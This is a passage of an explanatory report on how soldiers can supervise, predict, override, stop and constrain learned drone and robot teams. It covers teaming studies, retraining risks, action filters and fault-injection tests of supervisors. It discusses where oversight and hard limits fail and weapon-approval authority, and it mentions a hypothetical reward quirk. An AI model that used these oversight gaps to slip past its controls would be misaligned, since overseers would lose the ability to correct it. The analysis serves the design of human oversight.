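In the flight, the evaders made the pursuers meet and reached the goal, but they flew past the pursuers first and only then drew them together. Llanes and colleagues call this a major difference from the simulation. Someone who had learned what to expect from the simulation would have predicted the result but not how the evaders achieved it. This matters for a supervisor because evaders that fly straight past their pursuers might look as if they had failed.

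The flight was also easier than the simulation in some respects. The software counted pursuers as colliding when they came within 0.5 metres of each other, compared with 0.2 metres in simulation. An evader could reach the goal at up to 0.6 metres a second, compared with 0.1. A motion-capture system tracked every drone precisely, and the evaders received every drone's position and which pursuer was chasing which evader. The drones in the village would have only partial views. Llanes and colleagues judge the flight comparable to their simulations but give no success rate for real flights, and they expect that using satellite positioning or onboard sensing would need more research.

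### Playing cards with a trained partner

The card game Hanabi has become a standard test of how well people and learned programs cooperate. Players share a score and build five coloured piles of cards, each running from 1 to 5. Each player can see the other players' cards but not their own. Hints are limited, so players have to work out why a partner gave a particular hint, much as the rear drone has to interpret a hover.

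For *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (2021), Siu, Peña and colleagues had 29 people play three games with each of two programs without knowing which was which. SmartBot followed written rules, while Other-Play had learned to play through a training method meant to prevent private conventions. The scores did not differ significantly, but people preferred SmartBot, trusted it more, understood it better and found it more reliable. One player complained about the learned partner: "I gave him information and he just throws it away."

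Even players who scored well with the learned program preferred SmartBot. All three who reached 24 points in a game with the learned program gave SmartBot the strongest possible preference. One of them had scored 70 over three games with the learned program and only 35 with SmartBot. Experienced players were especially negative about the learned program, while novices rated the two about equally. Siu and colleagues suggest that experts rely on recognising familiar situations, which an unpredictable partner makes difficult. An experienced platoon sergeant might therefore find a learned team more frustrating than a new recruit would.

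A newer experiment found a larger gap. In *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues, 2026), 94 students played two games each with a person, a rule-based program and a learned one. On a scale from 1 to 6, the students rated the person's cooperativeness at 4.1, the rule-based program's at 3.7 and the learned program's at 2.4. On the predictability item, the person and the rule-based program both averaged 3.7, and the learned program averaged 2.3.

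This does not mean that learning always produces a bad partner. The learned program had trained with the rule-based one, and programs trained this way tend to do badly with other partners, as Attig and colleagues expected. The students also found out whether their partner was a person or a program before giving their ratings.

*In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025), an experiment with 241 people that tested more programs, found instead that some learned partners were among the best rated. The team's score was only weakly related to how people rated the teamwork, with a correlation of 0.35, or 0.20 when a program that played at random was excluded. Squaring these correlations gives the share of the variation in ratings that is associated with the score, about 12 per cent and 4 per cent. An army that chooses the policy with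 the best results in simulation therefore learns very little about whether soldiers will want to work with that policy.

Training with better partners can help a learned program work with unfamiliar ones. *Behavioral Evaluation of Hanabi Rainbow DQN Agents and Rule-Based Agents* (Canaan, Gao and colleagues, 2020) found that most of the learned programs it tested played well only with partners from their training, but that training with one particular partner produced a much more general policy. In *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates*, Kantack (2021) built a model of a human player from 376 of his own decisions and trained a program to play with it. The model chose the same move as Kantack 64 per cent of the time. The finished program averaged 16.5 points with 21 people it had never played with, four more than the next-best program in the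 contest. It combined learning with twelve factors that Kantack had picked by hand, such as the value of playing a card, so a program can be partly learned and partly programmed.

Results from Hanabi, a card game, are weak evidence about how soldiers would work with robots. Hanabi players take turns, and a mistake loses a few points. They play as partners, whereas a platoon leader mostly supervises. The rules deliberately restrict communication, but engineers can let a drone report what it is doing. Most participants played only a few games with each program, while a platoon could train with its robots for months. Siu and colleagues themselves warned in 2021 against generalising beyond Hanabi.

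None of these ratings directly measures prediction either, since a player can like a partner without knowing its next move. But the games do show that a team can score well while its human member finds the machine baffling. The same is likely true of other tasks where the score doesn't depend on the person understanding the machine, such as a village search.

### Explaining what a learned team does

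Engineers can run a learned policy many times and summarise what happens. Boggess and colleagues record which robots complete which tasks in each simulated run and draw a diagram of the task order. For example, an arrow from the school to the market means the team searched the school first. If no path of arrows connects two tasks, their order is uncertain, because the robots act separately without a shared clock.

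Twenty people tested the summaries, which consisted of a table of which robot did what, a list of rules about the order and the three most common plans. They answered 4.25 out of 6 questions correctly, compared with 3.1 when they had a separate chart for each robot. The separate charts could mislead, because each robot's most likely sequence may not be part of the team's most likely plan. If north is the most likely direction for both drone two and drone three, a reader would expect both to go there, although the team may nearly always send only one.

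A second method answers questions such as "Why don't robots 2 and 4 do task C?" Each answer separates conditions that must hold from those that may need to hold. In a test with 21 people, these answers led to significantly more correct predictions than explanations that combined separate accounts of each robot.

These are among the best results available for learned teams, but the tasks took place on simple grids and people could read the explanation as they answered. The researchers also had to adapt the comparison methods from techniques for single robots, because none existed for such teams. In a simulated warehouse with four robots and 19 tasks, the method produced 153 conditions for one type of question, all of them "may" conditions, so a platoon leader could do very little with them. The summaries describe what the team usually did in simulation, so they would be least reliable when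 the village differs from the simulation.

People find even a single learned program hard to understand. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025), people had to identify a program's goal using different kinds of explanation. They were right 53 per cent of the time with the best kind and 35 per cent with the next best, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. An operator who is wrong about the goal nearly half the time will struggle to predict what the program will do in a new situation.

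People can still rate explanations highly. In *CausalXRL* (2026), users saw graphs of what had caused several programs' actions. On average, they rated their understanding of what the programs were doing at 4.63 and their ability to anticipate the next moves at 4.00, the lowest of six ratings. The ratings don't measure how many moves users would have predicted correctly.

A simpler approach is for the robot to announce its next task. The program in *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (2026) has one layer that picks a task and another that carries it out, so its announcements come directly from the choice it has made. The announcements helped people adapt to the program faster, particularly when spoken. But the program had no model of its human partner, so it could not point out a person's mistake or negotiate over who did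 what. In the village, "drone three is going to the house by the well" would be useful and easy to check, but no drone would announce that the whole team was avoiding the lane.

Leaders could also watch recordings of the team before a mission. *"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator* (2025) describes software that selects examples of a learned program's behaviour to show a person who can stop the program and take over. It cites experiments in which people worked better with an AI system when they had an accurate idea of its mistakes, and others in which explanations of its recommendations did not always help. Recordings of searches that went wrong may therefore be the most useful to a platoon leader.

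### When the team changes overnight

Retraining can make a leader's knowledge of the robots wrong even when they perform as well as before. Suppose the leader has learned that a hover at a fork means "east". Engineers retrain the drones overnight with recordings from the last mission, and a hover now means "west". The team still scores 10 points, so a performance test shows no change. But a leader who always predicted the rear drone's turn correctly before the retraining will now get it wrong every time. If only half the drones receive the new version, some pairs will also score 0.

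A retrained team may also lose old skills. *Learned Controllers for Agile Quadrotors in Pursuit-Evasion Games* (2025) describes how drones that train against changing opponents can forget how to handle earlier ones and cycle between strategies. A team retrained for a village with jammers might get worse at searching one without them. If armies could swap retrained coordination policies in the field, as the AUKUS partners did with recognition models, such changes could reach a platoon with little warning.

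A version notice could warn the leader, but it has to describe the change in behaviour, not just give a version number. Engineers can find the change by giving the old and new policies the same recorded situations and comparing their choices. Jeon and Kim compared their Hanabi programs this way on about 86,000 game positions. The more often two programs chose differently, the worse they played together (correlation −0.978). The one program that failed with all the others probably accounts for much of that correlation, but the method takes little effort and would catch the reversed hover immediately.

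Suppose the new policy's choices differ from the old one's in 300 of 10,000 recorded situations, and 280 of these are at forks. The notice could then read: "Drones now hover at forks when the west alley is open." It would still omit any changes in situations that the recordings don't include.

Retesting should cover the old missions as well as the new one, to catch skills the robots have lost. It should also test the soldiers who work with them. In a joint rehearsal, the leader could supervise the new version in a simulated village and answer SAGAT-style questions about where each drone will go next. If the leader got eight out of ten right with the old version and gets four with the new one, the platoon needs more practice, even if the drones now search faster.

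These precautions are inferred from the experiments, and nobody appears to have tested them with soldiers and a learned team. They also take time, which an army may not have if a new enemy jammer has made the old version useless. A commander who has to send out an unfamiliar version could at least assign it fewer streets, keep it away from the armed robots and have someone watch the forks.

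## Can the commander step in, and does stepping in help?

A commander can step in at several levels, from drawing a boundary before launch to steering a single robot. In simulated swarms, human input has often improved the result, but it has also broken groups apart, and people tend to give orders too early. Stepping in is probably riskier with a learned team, because each robot's policy suits the partners it trained with, and a robot under human control behaves differently from those partners.

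### From a boundary to a stop button

The table lists the main forms of intervention from broadest to narrowest, with a complete stop last. The times are rough guesses for a platoon leader with eight robots and a well-designed tablet.

| Intervention | What the leader must know | Time needed | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting limits before launch | The ground, the plan and what the robots might do | Minutes, before anything moves | The leader forgets a limit |
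| Choosing or changing a play | What the play makes the group do, and whether it fits | 5–10 s to order, perhaps a minute to take effect | The whole group does the wrong thing |
| Retasking a subgroup | Which robots are free, and what they will leave undone | 10–30 s | A gap opens where the robots came from |
| Taking over one robot | What is around it, and what its neighbours are doing | About 10 s, then constant attention | The leader loses track of the other seven |
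| Stopping everything | What is under, behind and in front of each robot | 1–2 s, plus braking | The robots stop somewhere dangerous |

A play is a named group behaviour with a few settings. In the village, the leader might call "search street", pick the lane behind the mosque, and ask for two drones flying no lower than ten metres. The commanders at Fort Campbell had a library of such plays, which Adams and colleagues call tactics, including cordoning off a place and exploring the inside of a building. Calling a play is quick because software fills in the details, but the leader has to remember them. If "cordon" also moves the two armed ground robots onto the road, a leader who has forgotten this will send them there unintentionally with one tap.

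Plays also depend on working equipment. Taranta and colleagues report that robots sometimes sat idle because hardware errors and insufficient automation prevented the operator from giving the swarm new work.

Commanders can plan a series of plays in advance, but this is hard to do well. In *Human Interaction Through an Optimal Sequencer to Control Robotic Swarms*, Li, Nam and colleagues asked 21 people to guide ten simulated robots past obstacles by listing group behaviours and how long each should last. People had four minutes for each map and solved about three-quarters of them. Eleven of the participants could have software choose the behaviours after they entered the durations. They used this option in only a quarter of their attempts and solved no more maps than the others. Li and colleagues conclude that planning a sequence is harder than switching behaviours as the robots move, although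 they did not test live switching on the same task.

How quickly an order takes effect depends on how it spreads through the group. *Robust Human Interaction with Robotic Swarms* (Sycara, 2016) compares two ways of leading a swarm through one of its members. In one example, an order took 20 rounds of communication when the robots recognised the leader and passed its order on, and 4,000 rounds when they treated the leader as an ordinary neighbour and gradually adjusted to match it. At ten rounds a second, that is two seconds compared with almost seven minutes. The second method copes better with errors, but it is too slow to stop a robot from entering a courtyard.

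A commander can redirect part of a group by selecting particular robots or by placing a beacon on the map that attracts those nearby. *Transparency's Influence on Human-Collective Interactions* cites research in which selection generally worked better, though beacons had an advantage in larger swarms because they required less from the operator. With only six drones, the platoon leader can redirect two by selecting them.

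Taking over one robot gives the leader the most precise control, but a person doesn't always steer better than the robot's learned policy. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people familiar with remote control supervised a simulated robot while it learned three tasks. They tended to step in when the robot's progress stalled. By the researchers' measure, the person's action was better than the robot's in only 51.8 to 69.9 per cent of corrections.

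The moment of takeover is itself risky. *ROVE* (2026), a paper on humanoid robots, cites evidence that a mismatch at takeover can make a robot's pose jump abruptly and its performance suffer afterwards. Something similar might happen if a ground robot was slowing for a corner and the leader took over with the joystick fully forward.

### Why a stop can be dangerous

A stop is the quickest order to give, but it can be the wrong one. Suppose a drone is flying at ten metres a second, twenty metres above a crowded street, and the stop button cuts its motors. Ignoring air resistance, it falls for two seconds and hits the ground about twenty metres further on, at about 22 metres a second. If the button makes the drone hover instead, the people below are safe until the battery runs low, and if it makes the drone land, the drone comes down slowly among them.

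A robot might be leading a squad down a narrow lane when someone starts shooting at them. If the squad leader stops the robot there, it blocks the way forward and leaves the soldiers behind it stuck under fire. It is safer to order the robot to leave the lane and then stop.

Stopping the whole team also drains the drones' batteries while they hover, and the riflemen lose the search they were relying on. A leader worried about a machine gun doesn't need to stop the drones. Separate orders to hold fire, pause, land and cut power would let the leader remove the danger without creating another, as long as the orders are easy to tell apart on the tablet.

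The Fort Campbell exercise worked similarly. When the simulated enemy disabled a drone, it gave up its task, flew back to the launch area by itself and landed. A disabled ground robot drove to a medic. In both cases the task ended at once, but the machine kept moving until it reached a suitable place.

### Why waiting can help a swarm

An independent robot usually performs worse the longer a person ignores it. A swarm can behave differently because it needs time to settle after an order. If a second order arrives too soon, the swarm may perform worse than if the person had waited. Researchers call this effect neglect benevolence.

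Walker, Nunnally and colleagues (2012), in *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction*, had 21 people guide 40 simulated robots around a square field to find 40 targets. A target counted only when at least six robots detected it at once, so the robots had to stay together. People mostly gave the swarm a direction of travel. Each robot's estimate of that direction was off, often by 60 degrees or more, and every two seconds the robot averaged its heading with its neighbours' to correct the error.

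Suppose the operator orders a heading of 90 degrees, and three robots turn to 60, 90 and 120. If all three can sense one another, one round of averaging their headings brings them all to 90. If the operator gives a new order before then, the robots make new errors. The robots moved at half a metre a second and could sense neighbours only within four metres. Without any correction, two robots that set off together with headings 60 degrees apart would lose contact after eight seconds.

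Each person tried the task without delay, with a ten-second delay in each direction, and with the same delay plus a display that predicted where the robots would be.

| | No delay | Delay | Delay with prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heading orders given | 27.8 | 17.8 | 18.9 |
| Connectedness of the swarm | 0.084 | 0.111 | 0.116 |
| Targets found | 19.9 | 16.7 | 18.9 |

People gave fewer orders when they had to wait for the results, and their swarms stayed better connected. Walker and colleagues take this as evidence of neglect benevolence. The experiment shows that frequent orders can pull a swarm apart. But people with the delay also found significantly fewer targets, so it doesn't show that waiting improved the mission.

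Later work gives clearer examples. *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms* (2014) defined the idea formally. Roughly, a swarm shows neglect benevolence if, in some state, giving an order immediately leads to a worse result than giving it later. Sycara, who worked on both studies, describes a simulated swarm that received a new goal. The swarm split and only four robots reached the goal when the order came immediately, but all of them reached it when the order came later. In another demonstration, where robots had to change formation, an order at 10.0 seconds was too early and the best time was 20.6 seconds.

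The researchers also proved that neglect benevolence exists in every stable linear system whose rules don't change over time, a standard class of mathematical models. This result is broad, but it doesn't cover most learned policies, which are not linear, and it doesn't specify how long a commander should wait.

*Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction* (Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues, 2015) found that people can learn roughly when to give the order, and that a display showing how close the robots are to agreement can help. But according to Li and colleagues, people in that research almost always acted before the best moment. The commander at Fort Campbell may also have acted too early with the blocked drones on visitor day.

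Waiting makes sense when it would only make the search slower or less orderly. If a ground robot is approaching children, the leader should stop it even if that disrupts the rest of the search.

### When human input improves the result

Waiting matters less if the person's order is wrong. In *Moderating Operator Influence in Human-Swarm Systems*, Ashcraft, Goodrich and Crandall tested whether people helped a simulated swarm of 100 robots. The robots behaved like honeybees looking for a nest. They searched for sites, returned to a hub, recruited others to the best sites and then settled on one. Without human input, they chose the best site in 34 per cent of 300 runs.

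Thirty-six people then each used beacons in three runs to draw robots towards parts of the map. People who could place eight beacons at once got the swarm to the best site 69 per cent of the time. The figure was 61 per cent with one beacon and 50 per cent with one beacon plus software that limited its pull. So people helped on average, although some had accurate information about the sites that the robots had to discover for themselves.

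The best amount of control depended on how accurate the map was. With an accurate map, people with one beacon succeeded in 11 of 12 runs, and people with eight succeeded in 6. When the map labelled the sites wrongly, people with eight beacons succeeded in 11 runs, and people with one succeeded in 7. Ashcraft and colleagues noticed that people with many beacons were more likely to explore and check the map. These differences are suggestive at best, because each combination had only 12 runs.

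Too many orders could also stop the swarm from deciding. It failed to settle on any site in 7 of 36 runs with eight beacons, compared with 1 of 36 with one beacon.

The worst results came from a simulated operator that kept pushing the robots towards whichever site its map labelled best. When the labels were wrong, the swarm found the best site in none of 30 runs with eight beacons and in one of 30 with a single beacon, compared with 34 per cent of runs without an operator. In another simulation, traps surrounded the best site. An operator who didn't know about them lost at least 80 per cent of the robots when using a strong type of beacon, but no more than 21 per cent when using a weaker type that affected only robots already exploring nearby.

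People therefore seem to help most when they know something the robots don't and change their plans when the robots report something unexpected. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) cites a similar pattern in real search-and-rescue missions, where people helped by redirecting robots to cover the ground better or get through difficult terrain, but some of their other interventions were unnecessary or harmful. Sending a drone to the neglected lane in the village is a helpful intervention because it improves coverage.

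### Overriding one member of a trained team

The honeybee robots followed written rules, but in a learned team, an order to one robot can mislead the others. For example, the two drones at the fork learned that a hover by the front drone means the east alley is open. The leader takes over the front drone and hovers briefly to look into a doorway when the west alley is the open one. The rear drone, which the leader has given no order, responds to the hover by going east and flies into the net.

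Experiments on stepping in mostly replace or disable a team member instead of putting a person in control. *Coach-assisted Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Framework for Unexpected Crashed Agents* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) began with two simulated agents that had to press two buttons. During training, each learned to press the nearer button. When one agent froze, the other pressed its own button and then wandered about. It could have pressed the second button too, but it had never needed to during training, and it couldn't see that its partner was stuck.

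They then trained teams to fight battles in the computer game StarCraft II, and made some members act at random. In one battle, this caused a working teammate to stop acting sensibly too. The table shows win rates for a team of eight. The second column can be calculated from the first because each member had the same independent chance of failing.

| Chance that each member fails | Chance that at least one fails | Ordinary training | Training with failures |
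|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 94.1% | 94.2% |
| 5% | 34% | 82.3% | 89.4% |
| 10% | 57% | 71.6% | 81.1% |

Part of the drop comes from having fewer useful fighters, and the experiment doesn't separate this from the effect of confusion among the others. Training with failures helped, but in a more evenly matched battle, teams trained this way still won only 51.7 per cent of the time at the highest failure rate, compared with 43.6 per cent for teams with ordinary training.

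A competent substitute may do much less damage than a failing one. Fujimoto, Suetterlein and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Impact of Distribution Shift on Reinforcement Learning Performance*, trained five agents together in a power-system simulation, then swapped some of them during operation. Replacing one or two with agents from a separately trained group made little difference. Replacing three caused a large drop in performance, and replacing just one with an untrained agent caused an even larger drop. Swapping in trained agents did less harm here than in the Hanabi results, where every mixed pair did worse, probably because the tasks differ in how much partners rely on private signals.

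A leader takes over a robot for a reason, unlike an untrained agent or one that acts at random. Experiments often use random actions to imitate a disturbed team member, as *Addressing Exogenous Variability in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does. Under the leader's control, the robot may do its own job better while its neighbours do theirs worse. None of these experiments measured that trade-off with a person at the controls, so the size of the problem for a real robot team is unknown.

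Engineers can train a team to work with a wider range of partners, though *NestRL* (2026) still calls this a central challenge. *ROTATE* (2025) describes a training method meant to overcome it. In a cooperative cooking game, the researchers paired agents trained with this method with simulated humans that imitated recorded human play. Depending on the kitchen, the pairs scored 61 to 87 per cent of what the simulated human scored with a copy of itself. With some other training methods, the pairs scored as low as 25 per cent in one kitchen.

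Handing control back to the policy may also cause problems, because the leader may have left the robot somewhere the policy would never have taken it. *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) measures this kind of recovery separately. It disturbs a trained team, then starts a new run from the resulting state and records how well the team recovers. The same method would suit testing how a team recovers after a leader has steered a robot into the wrong street. Until someone tests this, the leader could reduce the risk by changing a robot's task instead of steering it, so that the policy still controls how it moves.

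### When the link drops

A leader can't do any of this without a working link. Robots therefore need an instruction in advance for what to do when they lose contact, and each option can go wrong:

- **Return.** The drone comes home with its pictures, but it abandons its streets, and an enemy can follow it to the platoon.
- **Hold.** The robot waits for the link to come back. It may be waiting where the jamming is strongest, and a drone's battery runs down.
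- **Continue.** The search goes on, but nobody can correct it.
- **Land or park.** The robot stops using its battery, but it may come down among people, block a road or fall into enemy hands.

Once contact is lost, nobody can choose between these options. Whoever picked the setting before launch, perhaps from a menu and without much thought, has already decided what the robot will do in the courtyard. A leader who wants a say in that decision needs to have it before launch.

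The setting must also specify how long a robot waits before treating the link as lost. The robots at Fort Campbell needed a clear line of sight to a base station, so they regularly lost contact for a while. A drone that flew home after two seconds without contact would rarely finish its work on a street. But waiting drains the battery. A drone 600 metres away that flies at five metres a second needs 120 seconds to get home, so with 150 seconds of battery left it can wait at most 30 seconds.

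A setting that suits one drone may be bad for the team. If a jammer cuts off all six drones at once and each is set to return, the search ends and all six converge on the same landing spot. An enemy who learns the setting can send the drones away at will by jamming them. The leader could instead have two drones return with what they have found while the others continue inside the boundary. For the ground robots, a sensible setting might be to make the gun safe at once and then reverse to the last covered position.

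A partly broken link causes subtler problems. The leader may send an order to stop and never learn whether it arrived. If the order arrives forty seconds late, the robot may stop in the middle of a junction for a reason that no longer exists. Orders should therefore expire, and the tablet should show how old each robot's last report is instead of leaving its icon unchanged.

The rest of a learned team may also react if drone five stops sending its position. The other drones may leave its streets to it or all rush to cover them, depending on what happened in training. Engineers can find out which by cutting links in simulation before the mission.

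### Hard limits around a learned policy

Engineers don't have to trust a learned policy to respect a boundary. They can put a separate program, written by hand, between the policy and the motors. The policy proposes an action *a* = π(*o*), and the program, often called an action filter, checks it:

action sent = *a* if *a* is permitted, otherwise the nearest permitted action

For a geographic boundary, the filter has to slow the robot before it gets there. A robot moving at speed *v* that can brake at *b* needs a distance of *v*²/(2*b*) to stop. With a distance *d* left to the boundary, the highest permitted speed is therefore

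*v*_max = √(2*bd*)

If a ground robot can brake at one metre per second squared, the filter lets it travel at two metres a second until it is two metres from the boundary. Half a metre away, the filter allows only one metre a second. Engineers can prove that this robot won't cross the boundary whatever the policy outputs, so the proof still holds after the policy is retrained.

The proof depends on its assumptions. On wet cobbles the robot might brake only half as hard, need four metres to stop and end up two metres over the line. If its position estimate is wrong by five metres, the boundary is too. Engineers can allow for both by moving the boundary inwards, but they have to guess how bad conditions will get. Jamming or false satellite signals could make the position error much larger than they planned for.

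A filter also enforces only the limits someone has written down. It can keep a robot out of the school grounds, but it can't detect that a family has moved into the house next door. Blocking the gun until a person approves a shot is a valuable guarantee, but it doesn't ensure that the person approved the right target. The filter also won't catch a drone's failure to visit the lane behind the mosque, because that breaks no limit.

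Limits can even cause such gaps. If a filter keeps drones three metres from any wall, none can enter a lane five metres wide. Two limits can also conflict. A drone in a corner of the boundary may have no permitted way to avoid another drone coming towards it, so engineers have to decide which limit takes priority.

In a learned team, the filter can also cause unexpected behaviour. If it slows the front drone at a fork, the rear drone may respond as if the slowdown were a signal. Training the team with the filter switched on should reduce this problem, because the robots then learn to account for each other's limits. However, moving the filter's boundary on the day of a mission then slightly changes the conditions the team trained for.

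### Testing with planted faults

The most direct way to test whether a leader can step in is to create a problem and watch how the leader responds. Sycara describes experiments in which people used a team of simulated robots to search for disaster victims while some of the robots broke down. In one experiment, where all the faults were of the same kind, people did better with either of two aids than with none. They fixed faults sooner with a panel that listed every broken robot than with software that gave them one robot at a time in order of failure.

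The second experiment used four kinds of fault: a stuck robot, delayed steering, frozen video, and a position that stopped updating on the map. This time the software could also put the quickest repairs first. People fixed robots best with either that order or the full list. But people with the full list did worse at finding victims and reported a higher workload than people whose software chose the next robot, which repair scores alone would not have shown.

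These faults triggered alarms, however, and a test of oversight also needs faults that don't. For example, engineers could train one version of the team with such a heavy penalty for crashes that it avoids narrow lanes, then use that version in some of the searches without telling the leader.

Each run should yield three scores: whether the leader detected the problem, how long the leader took to act, and whether acting improved the outcome. The last is the hardest to measure, because the robots might have recovered alone. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) handles this by picking 40 moments from a simulation and replaying each one with and without an intervention, from closely matched starting points. Fujimoto and colleagues recommend a similar method, which they compare to a car crash test. They run a disturbed team and an undisturbed one with the same random settings, so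 any difference must come from the disturbance.

Suppose a platoon leader supervises 40 simulated searches, half of them with a planted fault. The leader notices 14 of the 20 faults and gives an order in time for 11 of them. Replaying those 11 searches without the order shows that it improved the outcome in 8. In the 20 searches without a fault, the leader steps in five times and makes things worse twice. If the army reported only detection, the leader's success rate would be 70 per cent, though stepping in helped with only 40 per cent of the faults and did harm in 10 per cent of the searches without a fault.

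Nobody can replay a field exercise from the same starting point, so a trial with real robots would need many runs and give a less precise answer. Faults also couldn't be too common in the trial, because a leader who expects a fault in every second search will watch the tablet much more closely than one who has seen nothing go wrong for a month.

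## Who holds authority over the robots, and what do the rules require?

A platoon leader who has noticed the unsearched lane and has a working link still needs permission to send a drone there. Armies settle such permissions through their command structure and written rules. The main American rule, in its January 2023 version, requires weapons to leave room for human judgement. For some weapons, it also requires a demonstration that people can exercise that judgement, but it sets no standard for passing.

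### Command, control and mission command

Hepworth and colleagues use Australian military doctrine to separate command from control, terms that soldiers tend to use together. Commanders have responsibility, authority and accountability, and their work is to make decisions and lead. Control is the narrower power to direct part of what other units do, so that they carry out an order.

In the village, the company commander exercises command by deciding that robots will search before the riflemen go in, and answers for the result. A soldier who uses a tablet to redirect drone two exercises control. That soldier may have complete control of the drone but no say in whether it should be in the village.

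In mission command, a leader gives the purpose of an operation, the result it should achieve and the acceptable risk, then leaves the method to subordinates. The idea goes back about 150 years to the Prussian army. NATO has made it its overarching approach to command, though the armies that claim to follow it differ considerably in practice.

A detailed order might tell a sergeant to take the north lane at ten past six and stop at the well. A mission order might instead tell the sergeant to protect the riflemen against fire from the north, stay out of the school and call before crossing the stream. If rubble blocks the lane, a sergeant with the mission order can find another route without asking anyone, which helps when the radio has failed.

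### The case for "meaningful human command"

Hepworth and colleagues want to extend mission command to robots and replace the phrase "meaningful human control" with "meaningful human command". They define control as a relationship in which an operator directly oversees a machine and can intervene. Under command, the machine would choose its own actions within the commander's intent and within limits that engineers had tested and certified.

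Besides the argument about speed, Hepworth and colleagues point out that an operator who must always be able to intervene needs a constant link, which an enemy will attack. A robot with delegated authority can carry on without it. They also argue that command fits the way armies already assign responsibility. Critics of autonomous weapons fear an "accountability gap", where a machine does harm and nobody is answerable. Hepworth and colleagues reply that a chain of human decisions always leads up to someone sending the machine out.

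Hepworth and colleagues credit the phrase to a 2023 paper by Devitt, who meant something more limited. Devitt proposed that a commander approve in advance what a weapon may do in various situations, much as a patient can set out in advance which treatments doctors may give. A lawyer or an engineer can read such a list before the mission and object to an item. Hepworth and colleagues go further and expect the machine to work out for itself what the commander's intent requires in situations nobody listed.

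Their case depends on how many principles of mission command a machine can follow. They compare their assessment with Bunker's from 2020.

| Can a machine manage it? | Bunker | Hepworth and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting risk | Fully | Fully |
| Following mission orders | Partly | Fully |
| Following the commander's intent | Partly | Fully |
| Showing disciplined initiative | Partly | Fully, inside set limits |
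| Sharing an understanding of the task | Partly | Fully, if the commander's confidence in how it works is enough |
| Trusting and being trusted | Not at all | Not at all |

Disciplined initiative means acting independently towards the goal while staying within the commander's intent. Four answers improved between the two assessments, a change Hepworth and colleagues base on recent progress in AI, a review of the literature and their fictional story of a robot that drives a wounded soldier to hospital. The story makes the idea easier to picture, but it can't show that a real machine would understand the order, because its writers decided what the robot understands.

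### Can a machine be a subordinate?

A sergeant understands a commander's short order because the two have trained together, know the wider plan and largely agree on what would count as a disaster. If the order is to find everyone in a village before the riflemen arrive, and one building is a locked clinic, a sergeant would hesitate to break down the door in front of frightened patients, even though the order doesn't mention clinics. A robot would hesitate only if its training or limits made it do so.

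Hepworth and colleagues concede much of this. They note that researchers have measured shared understanding only from the human side, by asking how well people understand the machine. Nobody has measured how well a machine understands a commander, and there is no agreed definition of such understanding. So their favourable verdict on shared understanding is untested. They also aim to shape the machine's decisions through constraints and preferences rather than predict what it will do in every case. This is a real loss for a platoon leader, because predicting what the robots will do gives the leader time to act.

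Their story also shows how an order can mean different things to a person and a machine. The robot went two percentage points over the commander's limit on detours when its message failed to get through. On a 40-minute journey that is 48 seconds, and most commanders would be glad that it kept going. But the same reasoning would be alarming if the limit were the school fence. A human subordinate can usually tell which limits the commander would bend, but for a robot the commander has to mark the firm limits, and engineers have to enforce them separately, for example with an action filter.

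Learned behaviour can make a machine seem more like a subordinate than it is. Hepworth and colleagues imagine a supply vehicle that keeps following the platoon sergeant because a quirk in its reward function has taught it to favour familiar data when it chooses whom to follow. The soldiers might decide that it has bonded with the sergeant and start to treat it like the platoon's dog. They may then also believe that the vehicle understands what the sergeant wants, and give it vaguer orders than it can handle.

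Blame is a separate difficulty. A court can punish a sergeant who ignores an order, and the prospect of punishment or shame gives the sergeant a reason to be careful that a robot doesn't have. In Hepworth and colleagues' scheme, people keep the responsibility. But a sergeant who is given a job takes on part of the responsibility for how it is done, and if the commander gives the job to a robot instead, someone else has to take on that part.

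A US defence official told NOTUS, for *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that responsibility for lawful use "rests with the human operator and the chain of command". This leaves out the engineers who trained the policy and the people who tested it. Longo warns that unless an organisation spells out who answers for what, blame tends to fall on the operator nearest the machine. In the village, that operator would be the platoon leader. An operator in this position is called a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

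### Control over the whole system

The rival view is that control should be spread across the whole system rather than rest on one person at a tablet. Longo, who writes mainly about civil emergencies, argues that during design, use and later review, people must be able to understand, contest and answer for what a system does.

Decisions by several people led the drones to neglect the lane behind the mosque. An engineer set the crash penalty so high that the drones learned to avoid narrow lanes. A tester ran the team only in wide streets. An official approved the team without asking about lanes, and the company commander sent it to a village full of them. The platoon leader was the last person who could have prevented the gap, but was among the least able to, with only fifteen minutes and a display showing 95 per cent. An investigation that looks only at the platoon leader will leave the crash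 penalty unchanged.

Longo also describes how a design choice can become a rule. If an early version of the tablet shows the percentage of houses searched, the army may write a procedure that lets the riflemen go in at 95 per cent, and after a year of training nobody remembers that an engineer chose the number for a demonstration. Longo points out that whole-system control has a weakness too. An army can turn a principle into logs, checklists and buttons that demonstrate control on paper but leave the operator no better able to question what the robots are doing.

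The two views overlap more than their names suggest, since Hepworth and colleagues also want guardrails at every stage from design to operation. The views differ on what someone on the ground must still be able to do once the robots have left. Command seems sufficient when the limits cover what could go badly wrong, as they might for drones photographing roofs. It gives much weaker protection against dangers nobody wrote down. For the two armed robots, a platoon leader needs both well-made limits and a way to stop the robots at the gate.

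### Who may launch, approve, stop and hand over

Hepworth and colleagues cite a study in which US military cadets were more willing to deploy in a team where people directed the machines than in one where the machines directed the people.

American policy doesn't assign these powers by rank, so each unit has to decide who holds them. The policy does require anyone who authorises, directs or operates an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon to use appropriate care and follow the law of war and the rules of engagement, which are a commander's instructions on when troops may use force. The table suggests how the platoon in the village might divide the powers.

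| Decision | Who could hold it | Reason |
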